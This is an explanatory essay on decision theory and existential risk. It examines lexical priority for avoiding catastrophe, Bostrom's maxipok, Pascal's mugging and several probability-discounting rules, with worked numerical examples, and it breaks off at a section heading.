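# Probability Cutoffs and the Priority of Avoiding Existential Catastrophe

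## Why does putting catastrophe first seem to forbid every helpful action?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Examples include a pandemic that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Some philosophers think the loss would be so great that people who want to do good should put avoiding it before every other aim. But almost any action might, through some far-fetched chain of events, make such a catastrophe very slightly more likely. If avoiding catastrophe comes first, even that tiny increase seems enough to rule out a vaccination campaign or a new hospital. One proposed solution is a probability cutoff, which means choosing some very small probability and ignoring any possibility less likely than that. Whether anyone can justify such a cutoff, and what to do if nobody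 can, are questions for decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing what will happen.

In decision theory, a prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Which outcome follows depends on the state, meaning the way the world happens to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. The two possible states, one in which B cures and one in which C does, each have probability one half. Suppose a perfect cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its outcomes,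 each multiplied by that outcome's probability. This is 90 for drug A, and ½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0 for either of the others. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would work better.

The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which usually lets a large enough quantity of one good make up for the loss of another. Under lexical priority, considerations of the lesser kind, "however multiplied", can never outweigh those of the higher kind (Huemer 2010, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*). The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters match. Cardinal Newman held a view of this kind, since he thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering. A strict lexical rule about catastrophe compares options first by their probability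 of existential catastrophe. Lives saved, pain relieved and money spent count only between options for which that probability is exactly the same.

### One programme, four rules

An official can start a health programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives but also adds 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion, to the chance of existential catastrophe. In the first version of the case, turning the programme down leaves that chance unchanged, while in the second it adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

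| Rule | Refusing adds no risk | Refusing adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lexical priority | Refuse: any added chance of catastrophe outweighs the lives | Accept: 10⁻¹⁵ is the smaller addition |
| Expected value, if catastrophe costs 10¹⁰ lives | Accept: an expected loss of 0.00001 lives against 1,000 saved | Accept: refusing has an expected loss of 0.00002 lives and saves nobody |
| Expected value, if catastrophe costs 10²⁰ lives | Refuse: an expected loss of 100,000 lives against 1,000 saved | Accept: refusing now has an expected loss of 200,000 lives |
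| Ignore added risks below 10⁻¹² | Accept: only the 1,000 lives remain to count | Accept: only the 1,000 lives remain to count |

A loss of 10¹⁰ lives is somewhat more than the number of people alive today, and the figure of 10²⁰ includes people who would have lived later. An expected-value maximiser would be indifferent about the programme in the left-hand column if the catastrophe meant the loss of 10¹⁸ lives. The lexical rule has no such break-even point. The official must still refuse if the programme would save a billion people instead of 1,000, or if the added risk is 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁵.

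This absence of any exchange rate violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected value theory. Continuity requires that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that lexical rankings violate it. Suppose the best outcome is 1,000 lives saved, the middle one is no change and the worst is catastrophe. If avoiding catastrophe comes first, no mixture is exactly as good as no change, because any chance of catastrophe makes the mixture worse, and without that chance the mixture is better.

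The result in the right-hand column is stranger. The lexical rule requires the official to start the programme, but the 1,000 lives it would save play no part in the decision. The rule would require the same choice if the programme saved nobody or killed a million people. Expected value with 10²⁰ lives at stake also favours starting the programme once refusal becomes risky, mostly because of that risk, but it would favour refusal if the programme killed a million people.

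### When doing nothing is risky too

The most direct objection to giving strict priority to avoiding catastrophe is that it forbids too much. Huemer raises this objection against absolute moral prohibitions. On a person's evidence, nearly everything that could be true has some probability above zero. Any act might therefore break a promise the person made years ago and has forgotten, so someone who must never risk breaking a promise would not be allowed to do anything. If the prohibition instead applied only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a probability threshold between zero and one, which has its own problems.

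Doing nothing is also a course of action, and it has risks. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a well-known attack on the precautionary principle in environmental and health regulation on this observation. He accepts a weak version of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version calls for regulating anything that might endanger people or damage the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein objects that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

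Every option carries some possibility of death, so anyone who refuses all such options has none left. For example, the United States had a limit of 50 parts per billion on arsenic in drinking water and was considering a limit of 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might kill over 100 people a year, so the strong precautionary principle seems to require the change. But the change would cost over $200 million a year, and expensive regulation may itself kill people by making them poorer. On the low-end estimate that Sunstein cites, one person dies for every $7 million spent, so the change could cause as many as 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water charges would drive people to private wells with more contamination. Other precautions create risks too. Long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps useful ones from the sick, and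 a ban on nuclear power means burning more coal. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, rejects this charge and defends the strong principle as a rule that shifts the burden of proof on safety to firms, so that they have to research the risks of what they sell. This burden does guide decisions, since it falls on the maker of a new drug and not on the agency that delays it, but it treats the risks of the drug differently from the risks of the delay. Regulators may have good reasons to do that. Someone who puts avoiding existential catastrophe before everything else has none, because extinction caused by inaction matters just as much to them as extinction caused by action.

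Putting catastrophe first can mean two things. If it prohibits adding to the chance of catastrophe, it runs into Sunstein's objection, because starting the programme and turning it down are both forbidden in the right-hand column of the table. If it ranks actions by their chance of catastrophe, there is always something to do, namely whatever carries the lowest chance. A strict lexical ranking therefore doesn't paralyse anybody, but the chance of catastrophe determines every decision. Huemer illustrates this with a donor who thinks that a single artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of help to the poor. Nearly everyone has some tiny chance of producing one, given training and a salary, so that project could absorb all the charitable money in the world. A donor who ranks catastrophe first is in the same position as long as one more pound might lower its probability by any amount.

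The donor would also have to know which pound lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the example, the lexical rule's verdict depended on whether refusing the programme added 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to that chance or added nothing, and no official could find out. Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. Picking up a pen with the left hand rather than the right might, through a long chain of small effects, lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, or to fewer. Hilary Greaves has argued that where the evidence is perfectly symmetrical, as it is with the pen, one may treat the two probabilities as equal. James Lenman, who first developed the cluelessness objection at length, doubts that we have a principle strong enough to justify this.

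If Greaves is right, a follower of the lexical rule can sometimes treat two options as tied on the risk of catastrophe and go on to count the 1,000 lives. But the tie has to be exact, because a difference of 10⁻³⁰ in the probability of catastrophe would be enough to decide between them. A programme that saves 1,000 people also changes which children are born and what the government can afford next year, and there is usually a little evidence about the effects of such changes, some suggesting a higher risk and some a lower one. Greaves calls these cases complex cluelessness and thinks the appeal to symmetry fails in them.

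Expected value has the same problem, but how badly depends on the stakes. If a catastrophe costs 10¹⁰ lives, a difference in its probability must exceed 10⁻⁷ to outweigh 1,000 lives, and an official might have some idea whether a health programme makes that much difference. At 10²⁰ lives the threshold drops to 10⁻¹⁷, and the official has no hope of judging whether the programme exceeds it.

### Bostrom's rule of thumb

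One can conclude that avoiding catastrophe comes first without assuming a lexical rule, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did by comparing expected values. As Russell (2021) recounts in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with the size of the future. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ human beings, and an existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those lives. On Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate, lowering the risk of catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. This comparison requires a future of at least 10²⁹ lives, which a population of 10²³ would reach after a million generations. Bostrom inferred that for standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare and weigh risks by expected value, reducing existential risk should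 be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Bostrom later condensed this into a maxim he called maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, though it sounds like a lexical priority, and the argument behind it allows exceptions that a lexical priority does not. For example, with 10²⁹ lives at stake, an expected-value maximiser should still accept the official's programme if it adds less than 10⁻²⁶ to the chance of catastrophe.

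The argument can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with small numbers. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the value after a catastrophe set at zero. Write *b* for the baseline, in which the agent does nothing useful, and *x* for the action. Then the gain in expected value is

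(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

Maxipok is good advice when the gain from making catastrophe less likely is much larger than the gain from making the surviving future better. In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If bioterrorism is the only risk, eliminating it adds 1% of the future's value and the authoritarian control removes 5%, a net loss of 4%. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government.

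Bostrom recognised that maxipok depends on what the future is likely to be like. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, with little between. MacAskill and Assadi argue that they don't divide that way. This disagreement can affect the case for maxipok, whoever is right, because maxipok rests on a calculation. By contrast, a strict lexical priority would favour the world government even if it removed a risk of only 10⁻¹⁵ and caused a permanent 50% loss of value, provided the loss fell short of a catastrophe.

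### Pascal's mugging

Many people find Bostrom's calculation hard to accept because, as Russell points out, someone who gave up 100,000 lives to lower the risk by one part in 10²⁴ would almost certainly be giving them up for nothing. Ordinary expected-value reasoning easily leads to such trades. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory article on utilitarianism.net, first compares a charity that saves one life for sure with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and plenty of people would choose it. But a charity with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people also saves ten lives in expectation, and choosing it over the first charity means letting someone die for a gamble that will almost certainly fail.

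The general thesis is called fanaticism. In Russell's formulation, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good that is better to have with that probability than the smaller one is to have for sure. In a negative version, for any sure loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger loss that is worse to face at that probability than the sure loss is to accept. Fanaticism combines the idea that some things are good or bad enough to make up for very long odds with the idea that small probabilities count in proportion to their size, or nearly so. Someone can resist fanaticism by denying either the first idea, which is about value, or the second, which is about risk.

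Strict lexical priority goes further than fanaticism in one respect. As the probability of a disaster falls, a fanatic may need the disaster to be bigger to justify the same sacrifice. Under the lexical rule, avoiding the same existential catastrophe justifies any sacrifice, however improbable the catastrophe is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the best-known illustration of fanaticism in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a number of people far larger than a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion layers high. Yudkowsky worried about any reasoner that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. Because a few symbols can express an enormous number, the stakes in a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. He feared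 that an AI that reasoned this way would let "tiny differentials" between absurd possibilities override everything else in its calculations.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the case into a dialogue with round numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the man would pay back ten times the contents. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that a larger promise is less likely to be kept, a sensible defence that works well against ordinary swindlers. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000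 quadrillion happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Nothing in the story is infinite, so the usual objections to Pascal's original wager about eternal life don't help him.

One reply is that such chances cancel out. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. With stakes this large, even that slight difference is enough for the mugger's argument to work.

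The mugger doesn't need magic either. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger sits down in a pub and asks for a pint, relying only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute likelihood that everyday actions affect it. The same reasoning applies to the official and the health programme. Someone who follows the strict lexical rule is easier to exploit than Bostrom's Pascal, because the mugger need only make it slightly more probable that buying the pint lowers the chance of catastrophe, without citing large numbers. Bostrom's Pascal could keep his wallet, however many happy days the mugger promised, if he ignored probabilities below 10⁻¹², as the last rule in the table does with added risks.

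## What exactly is ignored when a tiny probability is ignored?

People have been proposing to ignore small probabilities for three centuries. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to Pierre Rémond de Montmort about a dice game that seemed to be worth an infinite sum, and Gabriel Cramer later simplified it to a coin game. Decision theorists call it the St. Petersburg game, after the journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. In the modern version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tosses. The player has a one-half chance of winning $2, a one-quarter chance of winning $4, a one-eighth chance of winning $8, and so on, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible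 prizes, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite fee to play once, even though the chance of winning $4 or less is three quarters.

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli answered that money matters less to people the more of it they have. That works for the original game but not for prizes that keep their value, such as extra days of happy life, and even with money the paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. Nicolaus instead suggested, in a 1714 letter quoted in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". Under the cutoff of 10⁻¹² from the health programme example, every prize from the fortieth toss onwards drops out, because the chance of needing exactly 40 tosses is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The first 39 prizes contribute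 $1 each, so the game is worth about $39.

Philosophers call such rules probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, a name Bradley Monton coined after Nicolaus Bernoulli. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that rationality requires people to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. His reason is that people who maximise expected value will, in cases like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

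In 2014, Nicholas Smith made the weaker claim that rationality permits people to ignore tiny probabilities. He holds that every lottery has some cutoff above zero, and that a rational person need not consider outcomes less likely than the cutoff. Everyone agrees that outcomes with a probability of zero don't count. But Smith argues that nobody can be required to apply a numerical standard with infinite precision, so the standard must have some tolerance, and a small enough probability falls within it. He lets the cutoff vary between lotteries because a single cutoff might allow someone to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

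Smith also had the Pasadena game in mind. In this game, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* units of value if the number of tosses, *n*, is odd and loses that amount if it is even. The terms of the expected value are 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in that order and half as much in another, and nothing in the game favours either order. A cutoff leaves only finitely many terms, so their order doesn't affect the sum.

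The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a permission is too weak to solve the original problem. Someone who considers every outcome and pays a fortune for the St. Petersburg game does not violate Smith's principle. Applying the principle to catastrophe raises a further problem, because Smith thinks the cutoff might not apply to prospects with only finitely many possible outcomes, and the official's health programme may well be one of those.

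Monton's stronger claim would help the official if someone can say how to apply it, but Monton admits to having no "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory to hand you just yet (sorry)". Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), is the most systematic attempt to supply the missing detail. Kosonen states the possible rules in turn and looks for flaws in each.

### Dropping unlikely outcomes

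The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, takes each prospect on its own and drops every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so they have to be scaled up in proportion, as if the chooser had learned that none of the unlikely outcomes would happen. Let *t* be the cutoff, and let outcome *i* have probability *pᵢ* and value *vᵢ*. The score of a prospect is then

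(sum of *pᵢ* × *vᵢ*) ÷ (sum of *pᵢ*),

where both sums run over the outcomes for which *pᵢ* is at least *t*. The prospect with the higher score is better.

To apply this formula, we have to know what counts as a single outcome. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so each order has a probability far below any sensible cutoff, but every shuffle produces one of them. Beckstead and Thomas describe a devil who offers ten years of happy life with probability one half. If ten happy years are one outcome, the offer is excellent. But the ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, and someone who lists these ways separately will ignore them all and see no value in the offer. A rule for choosing shouldn't depend on how finely people describe the outcomes.

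Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as different only if the chooser prefers one to the other. Someone who doesn't care whether they get a dollar or an apple would add the two probabilities and compare the sum with the cutoff. This solves the problem with the pack of cards, unless money depends on the order, and it still gives the right answer about the mugger, because an outcome as good as 1,000 quadrillion happy days remains extremely unlikely. It doesn't help when a prospect has a great many outcomes that differ slightly in value. If the official cares about every second of illness that the health programme prevents, the total might have so many possible values that each has a probability below 10⁻¹².

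Lowering the cutoff in such cases until some outcomes count doesn't always work. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a prospect can have a continuous range of outcomes, such as a length of happy life picked at random between zero and one year. Each exact length then has a probability of zero, so every positive cutoff excludes all of them. The prospect is plainly worth something, but naive discounting gives no way to determine how much.

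### Improvements that lower the score

Naive discounting goes wrong even when there are only a few outcomes and nobody disputes how to count them. Kosonen shows how with two prospects whose payments depend on a random number between 1 and 100. The cutoff is 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic short, and each dollar has the same value.

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
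|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Prospect A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The prospects differ only if the number is 50, in which case B pays $90 more. B is therefore better by statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. Few principles about risk seem safer. Russell, though willing to question much else in this area, writes that "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right", because the point of choosing better prospects is to get better outcomes.

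Naive discounting ranks A above B. A has a 0.50 chance of $10 and a 0.01 chance of $100. The rule drops the $100, so A's score is 0.50 × 10 ÷ 0.99, or about 5.05. B has a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.02 chance of $100. Since 0.02 is also below the cutoff, B's score is 0.49 × 10 ÷ 0.98, or exactly 5. Raising the payment for number 50 from $10 to $100 moves one per cent of the probability from a prize the rule counts to one it ignores. B's score would stay at 5 even if the large prize were a billion dollars.

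The rule also produces ties where there shouldn't be any. A prospect that pays $1 million with a probability below the cutoff, and otherwise nothing, gets the same score as one that always pays nothing. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* lists this among the standard objections, since a cutoff leaves people unable to make rational decisions about anything below it.

Such ties are easy to break with what Kosonen calls lexical discounting, which compares prospects by their discounted scores and, if those are equal, by their ordinary expected values. The small chance of $1 million is then better than nothing. But A and B are not tied, so A still wins by 5.05 to 5, even though B has the higher expected value, 6.90 to 6.

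Monton would deal with such cases by adding dominance as a separate rule. Kosonen considers one way to do this, which is to remove every dominated option first and apply the cutoff only to the rest. This would rule out A before its score is calculated. Kosonen finds the approach ad hoc, though she allows that some people may accept a less simple theory to get sensible verdicts.

The cases such a rule misses are a bigger problem than its looking ad hoc. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, a dominance rule doesn't help when one prospect almost dominates another. If B pays $9.99 instead of $10 for the numbers from 1 to 49, it no longer dominates A, because it is a cent worse in nearly half the cases. B's score falls to 4.995 and A's is still 5.05, so a lexical discounter who has added a dominance rule will still choose A, giving up a one per cent chance of an extra $90 to avoid losing that cent.

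Monton also replies that expected utility theory, the standard form of expected-value reasoning, violates dominance too. In this theory, values are numbers that represent the chooser's preferences. Suppose a perfectly sharp dart lands at random on a board, and a bet pays $1 million if it hits one particular point. The dart could hit that point, but the probability is zero. The bet therefore has the same expected value as getting nothing, although it is better in one possible state and worse in none. Adding a rule that the bet is better than nothing would violate the theory's continuity axiom. Any positive chance of $1 million, however small, would be better than the bet, and getting nothing for certain would be worse, so no mixture of $1 million and nothing would be exactly as good as the bet.

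This point shows that expected utility theory has flaws too, but it does little to defend discounting. An expected utility theorist goes wrong only over states with probability zero, by calling two prospects equal when one is slightly better, whereas a lexical discounter goes wrong over states with positive probability, by preferring the worse prospect.

### Dropping unlikely states

The rule ranked A and B in the wrong order because it ignored only 51 when scoring A but both 50 and 51 when scoring B. State discounting avoids this by ignoring unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes, and by ignoring the same states for both prospects. The numbers 50 and 51 each have a probability of 0.01, so it ignores both. A and B then have the same outcome in every remaining case and score 5 each, and the tie-break correctly favours B.

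Whether the cutoff applies to outcomes or to states also makes a large difference in the case of the official with the health programme. Suppose that humanity has a one in 1,000 chance of suffering an existential catastrophe whatever the official does, and that the programme would add 10⁻¹⁵ to it. If the official ignores only unlikely outcomes, the extra 10⁻¹⁵ counts in full, because the total probability of catastrophe is far above the cutoff of 10⁻¹². But the states in which the programme makes the difference between catastrophe and survival have a combined probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, so an official who ignores unlikely states will count only the 1,000 lives. People who say that one may ignore a minute added risk usually have in mind ignoring unlikely states.

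Excluding states also causes problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that it makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a far worse one. They will also refuse any bet on an excluded state, whatever the odds, since they treat its probability as zero. Breaking ties by expected value helps only if everything else is exactly equal. Suppose one of the official's two programmes adds 10⁻¹⁵ to the chance of catastrophe and the other adds 5 × 10⁻¹³, both below the cutoff. If the riskier programme saves one more life, a state discounter chooses it, although with 10²⁰ lives at stake the extra risk means an expected loss of about 50 million lives.

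States, like outcomes, can be described in too much detail. If every possible position of every raindrop makes a separate state, every state is improbable enough to ignore. One can again group together states whose differences don't matter to the chooser, treating two states as one if each option's result is equally good in both. But the grouping then depends on which options are being considered, and Kosonen examines three ways of handling this dependence.

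Pairwise state discounting compares two options at a time and regroups the states for each pair. Its defect is that it can produce cyclic preferences. Kosonen's example again uses a random number from 1 to 100, this time with a cutoff of 0.02. A long shot pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing. A sure thing always pays $10. A consolation ticket pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and otherwise $1.

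| Comparison | States below the cutoff | What remains | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot and sure thing | None, because 1 and 2 form one state with probability 0.02 | An expected $20 against $10 | Long shot |
| Sure thing and consolation ticket | Number 1, with probability 0.01 | $10 against $1 | Sure thing |
| Consolation ticket and long shot | Numbers 1 and 2, now separate states with probability 0.01 each | $1 against nothing | Consolation ticket |

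The long shot is better than the sure thing, the sure thing is better than the consolation ticket, and the consolation ticket is better than the long shot. Someone offered all three has no best choice, because each is worse than one of the others. This happens because the long shot gives the same result for the numbers 1 and 2, but the consolation ticket doesn't. Bringing in the consolation ticket therefore splits a chance that was just large enough to count into two chances that are each too small.

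Set-dependent state discounting avoids the circle by comparing all the available options at once. With all three options, 1 and 2 are separate states and both are ignored. The sure thing then ranks first with $10, followed by the consolation ticket with $1 and the long shot with nothing. But if the consolation ticket is withdrawn, which the chooser was never going to take, 1 and 2 merge into a state with a probability of 0.02. The $1,000 counts again, and the chooser should switch from the sure thing to the long shot. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option that is permissible to choose from a larger set remains permissible when some of the other options are removed. It would let anyone who draws up a list of policies change which one wins by adding a policy that nobody wants.

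Pairwise and set-dependent discounting have a further problem when A and B depend on different events. Suppose A pays $10 if a slightly irregular coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails and $100 if it lands on its edge, with the same probabilities as before: 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. B pays the same amounts on another coin, with probabilities of 0.49 for heads, 0.49 for tails and 0.02 for the edge. The cutoff is again 0.03, so every state in which either coin lands on its edge is ignored. Without those states, the chance of heads is about 50.5% for A's coin and exactly 50% for B's, so A's expected payoff is $5.05 and B's is $5.

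B doesn't statewise dominate A this time, because A's coin may land heads while B's lands tails. But B does stochastically dominate A. Stochastic dominance is the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Each prospect has a 51% chance of paying at least $10, while B has a 2% chance of paying $100 and A has a 1% chance. State discounting ranked B higher when a single random number decided both prizes, but it ranks A higher when two coins decide them, even though the probability of each prize is the same. A defender could say that it matters which states the prizes come in, but someone who only wants the money would find that hard to believe.

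Another rule, baseline state discounting, groups the states by comparing each option with a baseline, the prospect of doing nothing, instead of with the other options. The other options then make no difference, and there are no circles. But the rule still drops different states for different options. In the version with one random number, doing nothing pays $0 whatever the number. Comparing A with this baseline gives the groups 1–50, 51 and 52–100, so only 51 is negligible. Comparing B with it gives 1–49, 50–51 and 52–100, so both 50 and 51 are negligible. A scores 5.05 and B scores 5, as under naive discounting, so the dominated prospect wins again.

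### Capping and trimming

In all these rules the trouble begins when the chooser throws an unlikely prize away and shares out its probability among the other outcomes. Winning $100 is also a way of winning at least $10, and a discounter could keep that much of it. Stochastic discounting does so by building up the value of a prospect in steps. If the possible gains from smallest to largest are *v₁*, *v₂*, *v₃* and so on, the score is

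*v₁* × P(at least *v₁*) + (*v₂* − *v₁*) × P(at least *v₂*) + (*v₃* − *v₂*) × P(at least *v₃*) + …,

and the sum stops before the first step whose probability is below the cutoff. Losses get the same treatment in the other direction. Without a cutoff the formula gives the ordinary expected value. With one, it amounts to capping the prizes at the highest level that the chooser has a non-negligible chance of reaching.

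Prospects A and B both have a 0.51 chance of at least $10, which contributes $5.10. Reaching $100 would add another $90, but the probability is only 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so that step is ignored for both. Their scores are equal, and B wins on ordinary expected value. Raising a prize can no longer count against a prospect, because it can't reduce the chance of getting at least any given amount.

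Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas devised, reaches the same verdict by trimming both ends of a prospect, with its outcomes ordered from worst to best. A payoff lies in the left tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below the cutoff, and in the right tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the cutoff. The prospect's score is the expected value of what lies between the tails, which are used only to break ties. If a payoff straddles the edge of a tail, only the part of its probability inside the tail is trimmed, so the same share is removed from each end.

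For prospect A, trimming 0.03 from the bottom reduces the chance of $0 from 0.49 to 0.46. Trimming 0.03 from the top removes the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10, which leaves a 0.48 chance of $10. The score is 0.48 × 10 ÷ 0.94, or about 5.1. For prospect B, trimming 0.03 from the top removes the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10. This also leaves a 0.48 chance of $10, so the score is the same and the tie-break picks B.

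Tail discounting works much better with fine descriptions. If someone divides "ten happy years" into a million slightly different lives, these lives stay next to each other in the order from worst to best, and trimming the ends removes hardly any of them. Tail discounting also works with a continuous range. With the random length of life between zero and one year, trimming both ends equally leaves an average of half a year, which is what the prospect seemed to be worth.

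Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme case of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a leading rival to expected utility theory. Buchak's theory uses the same steps as the formula above but replaces each probability *p* with a weight *r*(*p*), which expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. In tail discounting, leaving aside the infinitesimal amounts that break ties, *r*(*p*) is 0 when *p* is at most *t*, 1 when *p* is at least 1 − *t*, and rises in a straight line in between. For A and B, *r*(0.51) is 0.48 ÷ 0.94, the same figure that trimming gave. Defenders of Buchak's theory have therefore already made part of the case for tail discounting, including the proof that it respects dominance. However, neither Beckstead nor Thomas recommends the rule, and Kosonen shows that both tail and stochastic discounting violate independence, so a series of trades can leave people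 who follow either rule worse off for certain.

### Totals or changes

Both rules also leave open whether outcomes are final totals (everything the chooser will have, or everything good in the world) or changes from the baseline. Kosonen illustrates the difference for stochastic discounting with a cutoff of 0.02. The choice is between $1 for sure and a gamble that has a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. Someone with no money ignores the loss and takes the gamble, which scores 9.90 against 1. If they have $2,000 in the bank and count changes, they still take the gamble. If they count totals, the loss would leave them with $1,000, and since they are certain to end up with at least that much, there is no negligible chance to ignore. The gamble then scores about 2,000 and the sure dollar 2,001, so they should refuse the gamble. When totals are counted, whether someone may ignore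 a risk can therefore depend on their savings.

Tail discounting, as Beckstead and Thomas define it, has a similar problem if the outcomes are totals. Suppose Pascal gives a one in a million chance to a heaven at least as good as anything the mugger has promised. The heavenly outcomes are then his best, so they fill the right tail. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion happy days lie below it, in the part of the distribution that counts, so Pascal has to hand over the wallet after all. The official has the same problem in the left tail. If the chance of catastrophe is already one in 1,000, a cutoff of 10⁻¹² removes only a billionth of that chance, and the 10⁻¹⁵ from the health programme is added to what is left, so it still counts.

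The cutoff was supposed to prevent such verdicts. But some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, so a discounter needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, and that letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't help. Tail discounting on totals scores each prospect independently of its rivals, so it can't produce circular preferences, but it does produce fanatical verdicts, as in the case where Pascal starts to believe in heaven.

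Kosonen therefore thinks counting changes fits the motive for discounting better. On that version, one calculates, for each state, how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing, ranks these differences, and removes or caps the extreme ones. Under this version, Pascal can keep his wallet whatever he believes about heaven, and the official can start the programme.

Applying a probability cutoff to changes from what someone already has can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays $1 if the number drawn is 1, $2 if it is 2, and so on up to $100. A stranger offers to raise the payment by $1 for every number from 1 to 99, on condition that the number 100 pays nothing. The possible payments would then be $0 and every amount from $2 to $100, each with a probability of 0.01. The offer makes the ticket worse, because its only effect on the list of possible payments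 is to replace $1 with $0. But measured as changes, the offer is a 0.99 chance of gaining $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $100. With a cutoff of 0.03, the holder ignores the possible loss and accepts.

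## What goes wrong when small risks are repeated or choices come in stages?

When people apply stochastic or tail discounting to final totals, they never favour an option that is worse in every respect, but this guarantee covers only a single choice. If a choice will come up only after an unlikely event, a risk that would count at that point may be too improbable to count beforehand. If the same choice comes up often enough, risks that are each too small to count can add up to a near certainty.

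### A bad gamble behind an unlikely event

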